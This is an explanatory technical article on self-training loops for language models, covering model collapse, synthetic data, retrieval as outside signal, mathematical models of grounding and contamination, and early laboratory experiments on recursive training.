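# Synthetic data and retrieval as outside signal in AI self-training loops

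## Self-training loops and the idea of outside signal

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write text itself. In a self-training loop, this model-written text becomes training data for the same model or its successor, and the process repeats. Mistakes from one round are included in the training data for the next, so errors can build up, and rare material can disappear because the model happened not to produce it.

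People who want to run such loops for a long time usually propose one of two remedies. The first is to make very large amounts of training text from real documents, or to check generated text, so that each round contains more than the model's own guesses. The second is to let the model search outside documents while it works. Both are meant to bring in outside signal (called "exogenous" in some papers), which is information whose content or correctness does not depend on the current model's distribution, that is, on the probabilities the model gives to everything it might write. Grounding is the correcting influence of this signal on the loop. It is unclear whether grounding stops the damage or only postpones it.

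### One turn of the loop

A die is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose someone has a record of sixty rolls of an ordinary die, ten of each face, and builds a "model" from it: a weighted die that lands on each face as often as the record does. One turn of the loop, or one generation, then goes like this:

1. Roll the model die ten times. Say the results are 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 5, 1, 3, 6 and 4.
2. Count the faces. The 3 came up three times, the 1, 4 and 6 twice each, the 5 once, and the 2 never.
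3. Build a successor die with those frequencies as its weights. The 3 now has a probability of 30%, and the 2 has a probability of zero.
4. Roll the successor ten times and start again.

No later die in this chain can land on a 2. This isn't an unusual result. In ten rolls of a fair die, a given face doesn't come up about 16% of the time, and at least one of the six faces doesn't come up about 73% of the time. Other faces are lost in the same way and none can return, so the chain ends with a die that always lands on the same face.

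*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the exact rate at which diversity shrinks. Diversity can be measured as the chance that two rolls show different faces, $V = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is the probability of face $i$. If each generation uses $N$ rolls, $V$ shrinks on average by a fraction $1/N$ per generation. A fair die starts at 0.83, and with ten rolls per generation $V$ falls to an average of about 0.29 after ten generations. With a thousand rolls, the loss is only 0.1% per generation, but the end state is the same. With an unlimited sample there would be no loss and no gain, because the best possible imitation of a model is an exact copy of it.

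Zenil and colleagues intend this as a narrow result about resampling, and real language models are more complicated. A neural network generalizes from its examples, so it rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero to something it hasn't seen. Its training also introduces errors that don't arise with a die.

Drift is the movement of a model's distribution away from the real one over generations. Model collapse is drift that ends in lost variety, lost rare cases or badly distorted output, a danger that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made widely known in 2024. How fast a loop drifts, and whether it collapses, depends a great deal on what developers do with old data:

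- Under *replacement*, they discard the old data every generation. The successor die learns from the ten new rolls only, and the 2 is gone.
- Under *accumulation*, they keep everything. The successor learns from the sixty original rolls plus the ten new ones, so the 2 still has ten rolls out of seventy, or about 14%.
- Under a *fresh data* rule, they add newly collected real data every generation. Ten new rolls of the real die would include at least one 2 about 84% of the time, so a lost face usually comes back quickly.

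Zenil and colleagues argue that published reports of collapse and reports of stability mostly don't contradict each other, because the experiments updated their models in different ways.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote, and the term covers procedures with very different amounts of outside signal in them.

In free generation, the model gets only a prompt. If a developer asks for a short textbook chapter on tides, the model writes it from what it absorbed in training. If what it absorbed about tides is wrong, the error goes into the training set, and no step in the procedure would catch it. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says in a footnote that a model can only generate data that reflects its learned distribution, and that important abilities may lie outside that distribution. It adds that developers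 can use more than a bare model to make synthetic data, as the other procedures do.

In rephrasing, a model rewrites a real document in another style or format and is meant to preserve the facts. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, use two versions of this. The first keeps a passage's meaning but varies its wording and cleans it up, including by removing stray fragments left by web scraping. The second turns the passage into a different kind of text. For example, it turns a sentence about where and when the Delphi method (a way of pooling expert forecasts) began into a question about the method's origin, with an answer from the same sentence. Yu and Xiong reward the first kind of rewrite for faithfulness only when it stays close to the source in meaning and structure and is no more than a quarter longer. They limit the length because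 a model allowed to write more tends to add material from its own memory.

In another method, the model proposes many solutions to a problem, a verifier checks each one, and only those it accepts go into training. The verifier can be a proof checker, a software test suite, a person or another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as the working method in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. It also warns that synthetic data carries a risk of collapse in creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses, where answers are hard or impossible to verify.

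Outside signal can come from checking a model's output as well as from human text. The rules of chess determine who won a game even if a program generated every move, and a proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter how confident the model was. Zenil and colleagues point out that the human-written share of the data can approach zero in such cases without closing the loop. Conversely, a large collection of real documents may correct very little if the model already represents everything in them.

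Developers mix these procedures freely, so a reader learns very little from hearing that a model "uses synthetic data". The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SKT, describes a training set of about 8.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Two pipelines produce the synthetic part. One builds reasoning and tool-use examples from seed documents, and the other writes text about chosen topics. Going by the descriptions, the seed documents bring in outside signal directly, while the topic pipeline may bring in little.

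### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets a model look up information. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the technique in 2020, when they described a system that searched Wikipedia. Software first splits a collection of documents into passages and stores them in a searchable index. When a question arrives, the system searches the index for the passages that best match it, either by shared words or by comparing numerical summaries of meaning. It then copies the best few into the model's context, which is the text the model draws on as it writes its answer. With retrieval, a model whose training ended a year ago can correctly answer a question about last week's election.

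RAG adds passages to the model's context but doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can therefore improve an answer without adding outside signal to a training loop. Retrieval can prevent drift in that loop only if information from the documents also reaches the training data. This can happen by three routes, and a fourth link runs the other way, from the model's output into the documents.

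- Documents can seed generated tasks. This is the idea of corpus-grounded self-play, in which, as Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, set it up, one model writes questions from documents and also learns to answer them without the documents in view.
- Documents can supply the reference answers. In *SPICE* the correct answer comes out of the passage along with the question, and the solver's reward depends on matching it. A developer could use documents for the tasks and still let a model decide which answers are right, and that would be a much weaker kind of grounding.
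- Documents can shape outputs that developers later train on. An assistant searches the web and writes a summary, and the company keeps the summary for the next training run. The successor then learns whatever the search turned up, along with any mistakes the assistant made in reading it.
- The index can receive the model's published output. Someone posts the summary on a website, a crawler adds the page to the index, and a later search finds it. Nobody has to plan a training loop for this to happen.

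The presence of model-written text in a source that people treat as outside signal is contamination.

### Why developers turn to these sources

The most common reason is a shortage of human text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock from the size of the web, using figures of about 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After accounting for the uncertainty in each figure, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted this estimate because only 10% to 40% of web text, after the removal of duplicates, seemed good enough to train on, while training on the same text several times could multiply its value by three to five. Epoch AI's summary of the work, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, gives the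 result as about 300 trillion effective tokens. The paper projected that training sets would reach the size of the available stock between 2026 and 2032.

Later estimates differ widely. In 2025, Epoch AI put the stock of public human text between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens and considered it plausible that developers would exhaust it before 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 10^13 tokens of high-quality public text, a tenth of Epoch AI's lower bound, and describes existing training sets as close to that limit. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what counts as high quality and from the allowance for repeated use in the 300 trillion figure. The exact number may not matter very much, because web text is growing far more slowly than the computing power developers use to train on it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the growth at 3% a year for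 web text and fourfold a year for computing power.

Developers can get more out of the text they have, up to a point. Yu and Xiong put the useful limit of plain repetition at around four passes. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that hiding random words in the input during repeated training was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text. Their models were small. Even if the gain carried over to the largest models, it would cover about three months of growth in training sets, which Epoch AI reports are growing by a factor of 2.7 a year.

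*AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024) reported the judgement that paying millions of people to write the missing text was unlikely to be economical. Models already produce text in the necessary quantities. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's systems were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or tens of trillions a year.

Developers would also like to depend less on human judgement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for this in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They observe that human evaluation gets more expensive as models produce longer chains of reasoning and take more steps per task. Near the limit of expert ability, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors at all. Under the arrangement Yang and colleagues describe, people would still set the goals and safety limits but would stop grading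 every example.

### The case for grounding, and the worry about it

Liu and colleagues give the strongest version of the proposal, which starts from two reasons why closed loops fail. First, factual errors in generated questions and answers compound when the model trains on them. Second, if the model that writes the questions has only the same knowledge as the model that answers them, the questions soon become easy and repetitive. Documents help with both problems. A passage can contain facts the model never learned, so questions drawn from it can stay hard, and the answer comes from the passage instead of the model's memory.

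People also keep writing new documents, and one document can support many different tasks, so Liu and colleagues describe a large corpus as a "near-inexhaustible external signal". Yu and Xiong, writing about synthetic data, similarly argue that models have so far underused the human text they have, and that faithful rewriting can get more out of it. If a self-training loop also has a proof checker or a test suite wherever one exists, and a retrieval system that takes in new pages every day, it is hard to see what would make it run out of outside signal.

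The concern is the number of models between the loop and the outside signal. Yu and Xiong's procedure is careful, but it relies on one language model to write the rewrites, a second to score their quality, and a third to judge whether a reformatted text is faithful to its source. The third was trained on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini. Its accuracy is 95%, presumably measured against more Gemini labels, and such a test can't detect mistakes that the judge and Gemini share. Starting from a human document is still a real advantage over free generation, but errors can enter at several steps, and the models used to detect them are not independent of what they measure. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors, and to models that learn to exploit it, as it rests less on independent evidence.

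Retrieval has a version of the same problem, because models write a growing share of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) found signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing in one in ten of the pages it sampled. Such pages can still carry outside signal, since a person can measure something and have a model write up the result. Whether they do depends on whether something other than a model determined their content, which search rankings don't measure.

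### Four outcomes

Grounding can leave a loop in at least four different states, so asking whether it works is too coarse. The die can illustrate all of them. Suppose a fifth of the rolls in every generation now come from a real die and the rest from the model.

Error is *corrected* if it goes to zero. This happens if the batches also grow without limit, say from ten rolls to a hundred to a thousand. The real rolls keep pulling the weights back towards one sixth each, and chance shifts the weights less and less as the batches get bigger.

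Error is *bounded* if it never goes away but stays under a fixed limit. If the batch stays at ten rolls, with eight from the model and two from the real die, a face can still go missing for a generation or two, but it returns. The weights keep changing, and the average squared error (the sum of the squared gaps between each weight and one sixth) levels off at about 0.19, compared with 0.83 for a die stuck on one face.

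Error is *redirected* if the loop settles on the source's own errors. If the batches grow again but the "real" die is loaded and lands on 6 half the time, the model will end up landing on 6 half the time too. Similarly, a language model that learns from an encyclopedia with a wrong date will learn the wrong date, and more grounding in that encyclopedia will only reinforce it.

Collapse is *deferred* if the loop reaches the same end state as it would without grounding, only later. Suppose each batch of ten again includes two rolls from a fair die, but the supply of real rolls runs out after twenty generations. Faces then drop out for good, and the chain ends on a single face as before. For the first twenty generations, though, the loop behaves exactly as in the bounded case, so an experiment that stopped at generation ten would not reveal the difference.

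## Mathematical models of a loop with outside signal

The simplest model of a grounded loop is a single equation. Let $P$ be the real distribution (the fair die, say) and let $Q_t$ be the model's distribution in generation $t$. The successor learns from a mixture in which a share $\alpha_t$, the grounding fraction, comes from the real distribution and the rest comes from the current model. If the successor copies its training data perfectly, then

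$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t .$$

Zenil and colleagues use this equation to work out how much outside signal a loop needs. Other groups have studied versions that add sampling noise, keep old data, or pool real and generated samples without labels. They disagree on how much real data is enough, mostly because they make different assumptions about old data and how fast the batches grow.

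### The residual factor

Subtracting $P$ from both sides gives $Q_{t+1}-P=(1-\alpha_t)(Q_t-P)$. Each generation removes a share $\alpha_t$ of whatever error is left, so after $t$ generations

$$Q_t = P + \beta_t\,(Q_0 - P), \quad\text{where}\quad \beta_t = (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1}).$$

The residual factor $\beta_t$ is the share of the initial error that remains. After ten generations with a constant grounding fraction of 0.1, it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A model that initially gave the 6 a probability of 30%, about 13 points too high, would still be almost 5 points too high.

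The grounding fraction can also shrink over time, as it would if real data became scarcer relative to model output. How fast it shrinks turns out to matter a great deal:

| Grounding fraction | Sum of the fractions over 10 generations | Error left after 10 | Error left after 100 | Error left in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 1.0 | 35% | 0.003% | none |
| $1/(t+2)$: 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 2.0 | 9% | 1% | none |
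| $1/(t+2)^2$: 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | 0.56 | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

For $1/(t+2)$ the product is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdots$, which simplifies to $1/(t+1)$. This loop is ahead of the constant one at first because its early fractions are large, but it falls behind from generation 34. For $1/(t+2)^2$ the product is $(t+2)/(2(t+1))$, which never falls below one half, so at least half of the original error always remains in the model even though every generation includes some real data.

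If none of the fractions $\alpha_t$ equals one, $\beta_t$ goes to zero exactly when their sum $\sum_t \alpha_t$ is infinite. The sum is infinite for $1/2, 1/3, 1/4, \dots$, but about 0.64 for $1/4, 1/9, 1/16, \dots$.

In an early 2026 version of the paper, Zenil proposed a stricter rule that the grounding fraction must stay above some fixed positive number. The $1/(t+2)$ schedule is a counterexample. The later version, co-authored with Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, withdraws the requirement as too strong, since a fixed floor is sufficient in this model but not necessary. This matters in practice because the actual share of newly written text could plausibly keep falling for a long time, which under the first rule would have been enough to make the loop fail.

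### Sampling noise

A real loop learns from a finite batch, so each successor copies its training data with some random error. For the die, this noise removes a fraction $1/N$ of the diversity $V$ per generation when every sample comes from the model. The reason is that noise leaves the average frequency of each face unchanged but raises the average of its square:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q_i')^2\big] = q_i^2 + \frac{q_i(1-q_i)}{N}.$$

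No face is favored, so the probabilities change randomly, with no preferred direction. $V$ is one minus the sum of their squares, so it must fall as that sum grows.

Increasing the batch size each time can limit the total loss of diversity. If the batches keep doubling, from 10 to 20 to 40 and so on, the successive losses shrink so quickly that about 81% of the diversity is never lost. But the surviving distribution is still slightly wrong, and nothing moves it back towards the true one.

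An average shows the effect of grounding more clearly. Suppose a developer tracks the mean length of a model's sentences, and that sampling adds random error with variance $\sigma^2$ in each generation. Without grounding, the errors pile up in a random walk, and the variance after $t$ generations is $t\sigma^2$. With a constant grounding fraction, each generation first shrinks the old error by a factor $1-\alpha$ and then adds new noise. The variance $v$ settles where the two balance, at $v=(1-\alpha)^2v+\sigma^2$, so

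$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha(2-\alpha)} .$$

At $\alpha=0.1$ this is about $5.3\sigma^2$, a level that an ungrounded loop passes after six generations. At $\alpha=0.01$ it is about $50\sigma^2$. Of the four outcomes, this is bounded error, and the bound is roughly inversely proportional to the real share.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derived the exact counterpart for a very simple language model. It estimates how often each possible next token follows a given context by counting. If $R_t$ is the expected squared error in generation $t$ and $n_t$ is the batch size, then

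$$R_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\Big[\,n_0R_0 + (n_t-1)(1-\alpha_t)^2R_{t-1}\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is new sampling noise and the second is inherited error. With constant $n$ and $\alpha$, the error settles at $R_0\big/\big(1-\tfrac{n-1}{n}(1-\alpha)^2\big)$, which reduces to the random-walk formula for large $n$. For a die with ten rolls per generation and a one-in-five chance that each roll is real, the full formula gives 0.20. The earlier figure of 0.19 was for a fixed split of eight model rolls and two real ones. With no real data, the limit is $nR_0$, the error of a model that always produces the same token.

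So with constant batch sizes, no later model is better on average than the first. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that if the real share $\alpha_t$ stays above some positive number, any batch sizes $n_t$ that grow without limit bring the error to zero. If the real share goes to zero, the batches have to grow faster. They proved in February 2026 that the error still goes to zero if $\sum_t\alpha_t$ is infinite and $\sum_t 1/n_t$ is finite. This showed, months before Zenil's correction, that the real share doesn't need a fixed floor.

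Zenil and colleagues give a somewhat different sufficient condition, which is that $\sum_t\alpha_t$ is infinite and $N_t\alpha_t$, the expected number of real samples in a batch of size $N_t$, goes to infinity. This allows the share of real data to fall to zero as long as the amount per generation grows without limit. In their example, the grounding fraction is $1/(t+2)$ and the batch size is $(t+2)^2$, so the batch at generation 100 has 10,404 samples, of which about 102 are real. If the batches had grown only in proportion to $t$, the number of real samples would have stayed constant and the error would have levelled off above zero.

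All of these results concern the end of a very long process. A developer may care more about whether the next model will be better than the current one. By Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula, a 10% share of real data guarantees an improvement if each batch is at least 5.3 times the size of the last. This condition is often stricter than necessary, but growth at that rate couldn't continue for many generations.

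### Keeping the old data

In the models so far, the successor learns only from new samples. Under accumulation, it also learns from everything earlier models wrote, which changes the calculation.

Suppose a company has one batch of real data and a model with some error. In every generation, the current model writes a synthetic batch of the same size, the company adds it to the pool, and a successor trains on the whole pool. The following calculation is based on the mixture idea, is not a published result, and ignores sampling noise. The first successor learns from one batch with no error and one with the full error, so it has half the original error. It writes a batch with that same half error, and the pool of three averages $(0+1+\tfrac12)/3=\tfrac12$. Every later batch has exactly the average error of the pool, so the error stays at half its original value.

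The real share of this pool is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, as in the schedule that removed all of the error, but the synthetic data is different. Under the mixture equation it comes only from the latest and most corrected model, while the pool still contains the first model's output with its errors at full strength. The percentage of real training data therefore isn't enough to predict where the loop will end up.

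Sampling noise makes the outcome slightly worse, but the error stays bounded. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a learner that estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution from a growing pool of data. The first model learns from real samples, so its only error is sampling error. If no more real data arrives, the expected squared error of the mean stays between its initial value and twice that value. This agrees with the case Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made in 2024 for accumulating data.

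Accumulation isn't safe for every kind of model, though. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the model that makes the training data most probable. They proved limits on the error that hold even as the original real data's share of the pool approaches zero. But they also constructed cases in which a loop collapses rapidly even though it keeps all its data and maximum likelihood would have worked on real data alone.

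Turgeman and Tirer also let new real data arrive, mixed with model output that the learner can't distinguish from it. For each generation, they multiply the real share of the new batch by that batch's weight in the whole pool. They found that the error goes to zero if and only if these products have an infinite sum.

With equal batches, the weight of a new batch is roughly $1/t$, because the pool keeps growing. Any fixed real share is enough, however small. A real share of $1/t$ is too small, since the products of weight and real share are about $1/t^2$ and have a finite sum. A share of $1/\sqrt t$ is also too small. A share of $1/\ln t$ is enough, but it declines very slowly. At generation 1,000 it is still about 14%, compared with 3% for $1/\sqrt t$. The $1/(t+2)$ schedule, which succeeds when developers discard old output and use growing batches, therefore fails when they keep everything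 and add equal batches. If each new batch were as large as the entire pool before it, its weight would always be one half, and the condition would again be that the real shares have an infinite sum.

The error converges slowly when the share of real data is small. Let $\alpha$ be the constant real share of new data and $N$ the size of the pool. When $\alpha$ is above one half, the squared error of the mean falls like $1/N$, the same rate as with real data alone. When $\alpha$ is below one half, it falls like $N^{-2\alpha}$. Halving the squared error therefore takes 32 times as much data at a real share of 10%, and about $10^{15}$ times as much at 1%, where the guarantee that the error eventually vanishes has no practical use.

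The error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation that started with twenty real samples and added ten per generation, it first rose by 25% at a real share of 10% and by 62% at a real share of 1%. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) gives a similar rate for a broader class of generators. If a generator's error would fall like $t^{-p}$ on real data, then with a real share $\alpha$ it falls at least as fast as $t^{-\min\{p,\alpha\}}$, apart from a logarithmic factor when $p = \alpha$. For the Gaussian mean, $p = 1/2$, and squaring the error gives the exponents that Turgeman and Tirer found.

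### Sources that are wrong or contaminated

The calculations above assume that the outside source is reality, but a document collection is only a sample of what people have written, and some of it is false. The next two cases are also new calculations from the mixture equation.

If the source has a distribution $S$ instead of $P$, the same derivation gives $Q_t - S = \beta_t(Q_0 - S)$, so the model converges to $S$. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a medical question 10% of the time and the source gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time. At a grounding fraction of 0.1, the model is wrong about 23% of the time after ten generations and approaches 30%. A checker that accepts wrong answers can shift the model toward them in a similar way.

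A biased source can have a large effect even if it supplies little of the data. Suppose 8% of each generation's data comes from an accurate source, 2% from a biased one, and 90% from the model. The model's own output doesn't move it toward either source, so the end state depends only on the ratio between the two. The model settles on a mixture that is 80% accurate and 20% biased.

Contamination is different, because the loop's own output comes back through the source. Suppose the current model wrote a share $c_t$ of the source and people wrote the rest accurately. The source then contributes $\alpha(1-c_t)P + \alpha c_t Q_t$. The second part is more of the model's own distribution, so it corrects nothing, and the effective grounding fraction is

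$$\alpha(1-c_t).$$

If half the source is permanently contaminated, grounding at 10% acts like grounding at 5%, and the error takes 14 generations to halve instead of seven. That slowdown is manageable, but the effect is far larger if the human share keeps shrinking. If the share is $1/(t+2)$ at generation $t$ and $\alpha$ is still 0.1, the effective fraction is $0.1/(t+2)$. These fractions still have an infinite sum, so the error goes to zero, but it takes about 1,500 generations to halve, or 125 years at one generation a month. Halving it again takes until about generation 1.5 million, because the residual factor now falls like $t^{-0.1}$.

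Mathematically, this error is corrected, but the loop would look almost ungrounded over any period that a developer could observe. Real contamination would probably be somewhat worse, because websites also keep the output of older models, which had larger errors.

Filtering can recover part of the lost signal. Bakshi and Chakraborty consider a detector that tries to remove model-written samples before training. If it wrongly discards a fraction $e_1$ of the real samples and lets through a fraction $e_2$ of the generated ones, the new real share is

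$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha(1-e_1)}{\alpha(1-e_1)+(1-\alpha)e_2}.$$

If a batch is 10% real and a detector discards 10% of the real samples and passes 20% of the generated ones, the real share rises to 33% and the batch shrinks to 27% of its original size. In the slow regime, the higher real share helps much more than the smaller batch hurts. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that when only 5% to 10% of new data is real, perfect detection in a pool of a million samples would increase the effective amount of data about a thousandfold. At 10%, the unfiltered pool contains a hundred thousand real samples but estimates the mean only about as well as a hundred real samples would on their own.

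Generated samples get harder to detect as the model improves. Even for an ideal detector, the fraction of real samples rejected and the fraction of generated samples kept must add up to at least one minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and model distributions give to any event. If that distance is 0.02, a detector that keeps 90% of real samples must also keep at least 88% of generated ones, so filtering raises the share of real samples from 10% to only about 10.2%. Each sample in this mathematical model is a single token, and a detector that reads a whole document has more evidence. Still, filtering works best against gross errors and becomes less effective as the remaining errors get subtler.

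### Whether processing can add information

Rephrasing a document and generating questions from it both process existing text without providing a new sample of the world. A theorem of information theory limits what such processing can achieve.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By the data-processing inequality, if a procedure produces $Z$ from $Y$ alone, without further access to $X$, then $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$. For example, if a witness writes down a car's licence plate without the last digit, rewriting the note may make it easier to read but cannot recover the digit.

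Zenil and colleagues write the inequality in a form that suits synthetic data:

$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;D,B).$$

Here $M$ is the unknown mechanism or fact, $D$ is the available data, $B$ is background information and $Y$ is the output. In rephrasing, $D$ is the document and $B$ is what the rewriting model learned in training. If a stronger model does the rewriting, facts missing from the document can reach the student through $B$, and so can the stronger model's mistakes. If the student does the rewriting, $B$ contains nothing the loop didn't already have. The later version of the paper also drops an earlier suggestion that a preference for short programs could get around this limit.

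Bakshi and Chakraborty prove a related result for convex losses, such as squared error. If a second dataset contains no information about the real distribution beyond what is in the first, then for any estimate based on the second there is one based on the first that is at least as good on average. This also covers accumulation, since reusing old real data adds no new information about the distribution.

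But the theorem shows only that such an estimate exists, and computing it requires knowing exactly how the second dataset was produced. A particular neural network, trained for a limited time on the first dataset, may not have extracted everything from it. Most of the case for synthetic data from real documents depends on this difference between what the first dataset contains and what the network has learned from it.

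An example from Zenil and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. A list has $n$ positions, all of them 0 except for a single 1, and the task is to find the 1. The list identifies its position completely. But a learner that has time to inspect only $b$ positions obtains

$$\log_2 n-\frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits on average. With 1,024 positions there are 10 bits to obtain. Inspecting a quarter of the list yields 2.8 of them, inspecting half yields 5.5, and inspecting all of it yields all 10. The list never changed. Extra computation made more of its content accessible without raising the ceiling.

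They also tested this in small experiments with sequences generated by short computer programs. The learners got only the first 16 observations and had to predict how the sequences continued. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, was right 54% of the time. A method that searched for all programs up to a certain length that fitted the same observations, and then averaged their predictions, was right 75% of the time.

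In a companion experiment, a learner trained in a loop on its own predictions agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, but its accuracy against the true sequence stayed at 54%. When it received independently verified observations at random points, its accuracy rose to 99%. When it chose which points to verify, its accuracy reached 100%, and it identified the true program after about 5 cycles on average instead of about 7. The sequences were tiny compared with natural language, so the percentages are weak evidence about large models, but the result illustrates that a learner can agree perfectly with the evidence it has accepted and still make no progress.

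Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and argue that the usual measures of information are wrong for judging training data. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit into a short program, so standard information theory implies that AlphaZero's weights contain almost no information beyond that program. That can't be the sense of "information" that matters for learning. The theory gives this result because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could immediately work out every consequence of the rules.

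Their alternative measures what an observer with limited computing time can learn. Among all probabilistic models $\mathrm{P}$ that run within a time limit $T$, take the one that minimises

$$|\mathrm{P}|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|\mathrm{P}|$ is the length of the model as a program, and the second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data $X$ once the model is available. The length of the best model is the *epiplexity* of the data: the amount of structure that a learner can extract. The second term is the part that still looks random. A string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity because there is nothing to learn from it, and a repeating pattern has almost none because there is so little. In practice Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. The quick method takes the area between a model's loss curve (its prediction error over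 the course of training) and the final loss.

On this measure, computation can create information. They tested it with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. A language model saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The three rules they compared are about equally short and cost the same to run:

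- Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern. The model learned it almost at once, so the data contained little structure.
- Rule 30 produces output that looks random. The model made no progress, and again there was little structure for it to absorb.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that are complex but partly predictable. The loss kept falling slowly throughout training, and the data had high epiplexity.

Presenting the same facts in a different format can change how much a model learns from them. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders. In one, the moves came before the final position, which is easy to work out from them. In the other, the position came first and the model had to predict the moves that led to it. This second task was harder and produced higher losses, but given enough computing power, the models learned more structure from it. This is one reason turning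 a document into questions, or into a different kind of text, might teach a model more than another pass over the original.

It doesn't show that the procedure prevents drift. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure and doesn't guarantee that the structure helps with a given task. Epiplexity also doesn't measure truth. A simulator built on incorrect physics could produce data with very high epiplexity, and a model trained on that data would learn the incorrect physics.

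More computation can fix an error only if the loop already contains the information needed to correct it. A model that plays a game badly because it hasn't worked out the consequences of the rules can improve this way, since the rules determine which moves are good. But more computation won't correct a wrong treaty date if no document in the loop has the right one. A good rewriting pipeline might keep correcting the first kind of error for many generations while the second kind remains.

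### What the models leave out

The mixture equation assumes that the real distribution $P$ is fixed, but language and the world both change. Bakshi and Chakraborty point out that model-written text may also influence how people write, so $P$ could move towards the models. A loop could then have a small measured error because $P$ had moved.

It also summarises the outside source in one number, which hides uneven coverage. Suppose each generation's batch has a million documents, a tenth of them real, and a certain topic appears in one real document in a million. On average, the batch will include a real document on that topic only once every ten generations. In between, the model's version of the topic depends on its own output. This might not noticeably raise the average error over all text for a long time.

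Proof checkers and other outside checks don't fit the equation because, as Zenil and colleagues note, their influence can't naturally be expressed as a share of the training data. A small $\alpha_t$ therefore isn't evidence that a loop built around such checks is weakly grounded.

The most serious omission is probably systematic error, which a neural network makes because of its architecture, its training procedure and the way developers sample from it. The equation includes only random errors. Suppose each generation also adds the same small error $d$ in the same direction. By another new calculation, the total error under a constant grounding fraction $\alpha$ then settles at $d/\alpha$, whether or not the developers keep old data. At 10% grounding this is ten times $d$, and larger batches don't reduce it. Under the $1/(t+2)$ schedule, with old output discarded, the error eventually grows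 by about $d/2$ per generation until something outside the equation limits it. The finding that a vanishing real share can be enough therefore depends on training without any persistent bias, which no real system achieves.

Turgeman and Tirer may have seen a sign of this when they repeated their analysis with an image generator. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and pooled real and generated images without labels. Most of the results matched the theory. With any constant share of new real images, every later model was better than the first, and larger real shares gave faster improvement. With no new real images, quality never improved, but the damage stayed within limits. When the real share was small, however, the improvement stopped after a while, whereas the Gaussian theory predicts that it should continue slowly forever. Turgeman and Tirer suggest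 that the simple training method or the small model may be responsible, but an error floor of the $d/\alpha$ kind would produce the same pattern.

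## Laboratory experiments on repeated training with real and generated data

Several research groups have run self-training loops with neural networks for three to fifty generations. By 2024 their results appeared to conflict. One group had concluded that keeping the real data only postpones the damage, and another that doing so prevents it. The groups used different rules for the training data, which explains part of the conflict, but they also differed in how much they trained each model and in which outcomes they called "collapse".

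### Language models that train on their own continuations

The best-known experiment comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into 64-token blocks, prompted the model with each block and had it write the next 64 tokens. The continuations became the training set for the next model, and the researchers repeated this up to a ninth generation.

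They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. When the loop kept no real text for training, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the first model's perplexity as 34 without explaining the difference.) When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Neither loop failed completely, since the model's perplexity had been 115 before it trained on any of these articles.

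The samples look worse than the averages suggest. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the generation 1 model wrote about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Later models wrote more text that the first model would have been very likely to produce and more that it would almost never have produced, so the loop was both losing variety and adding new errors.

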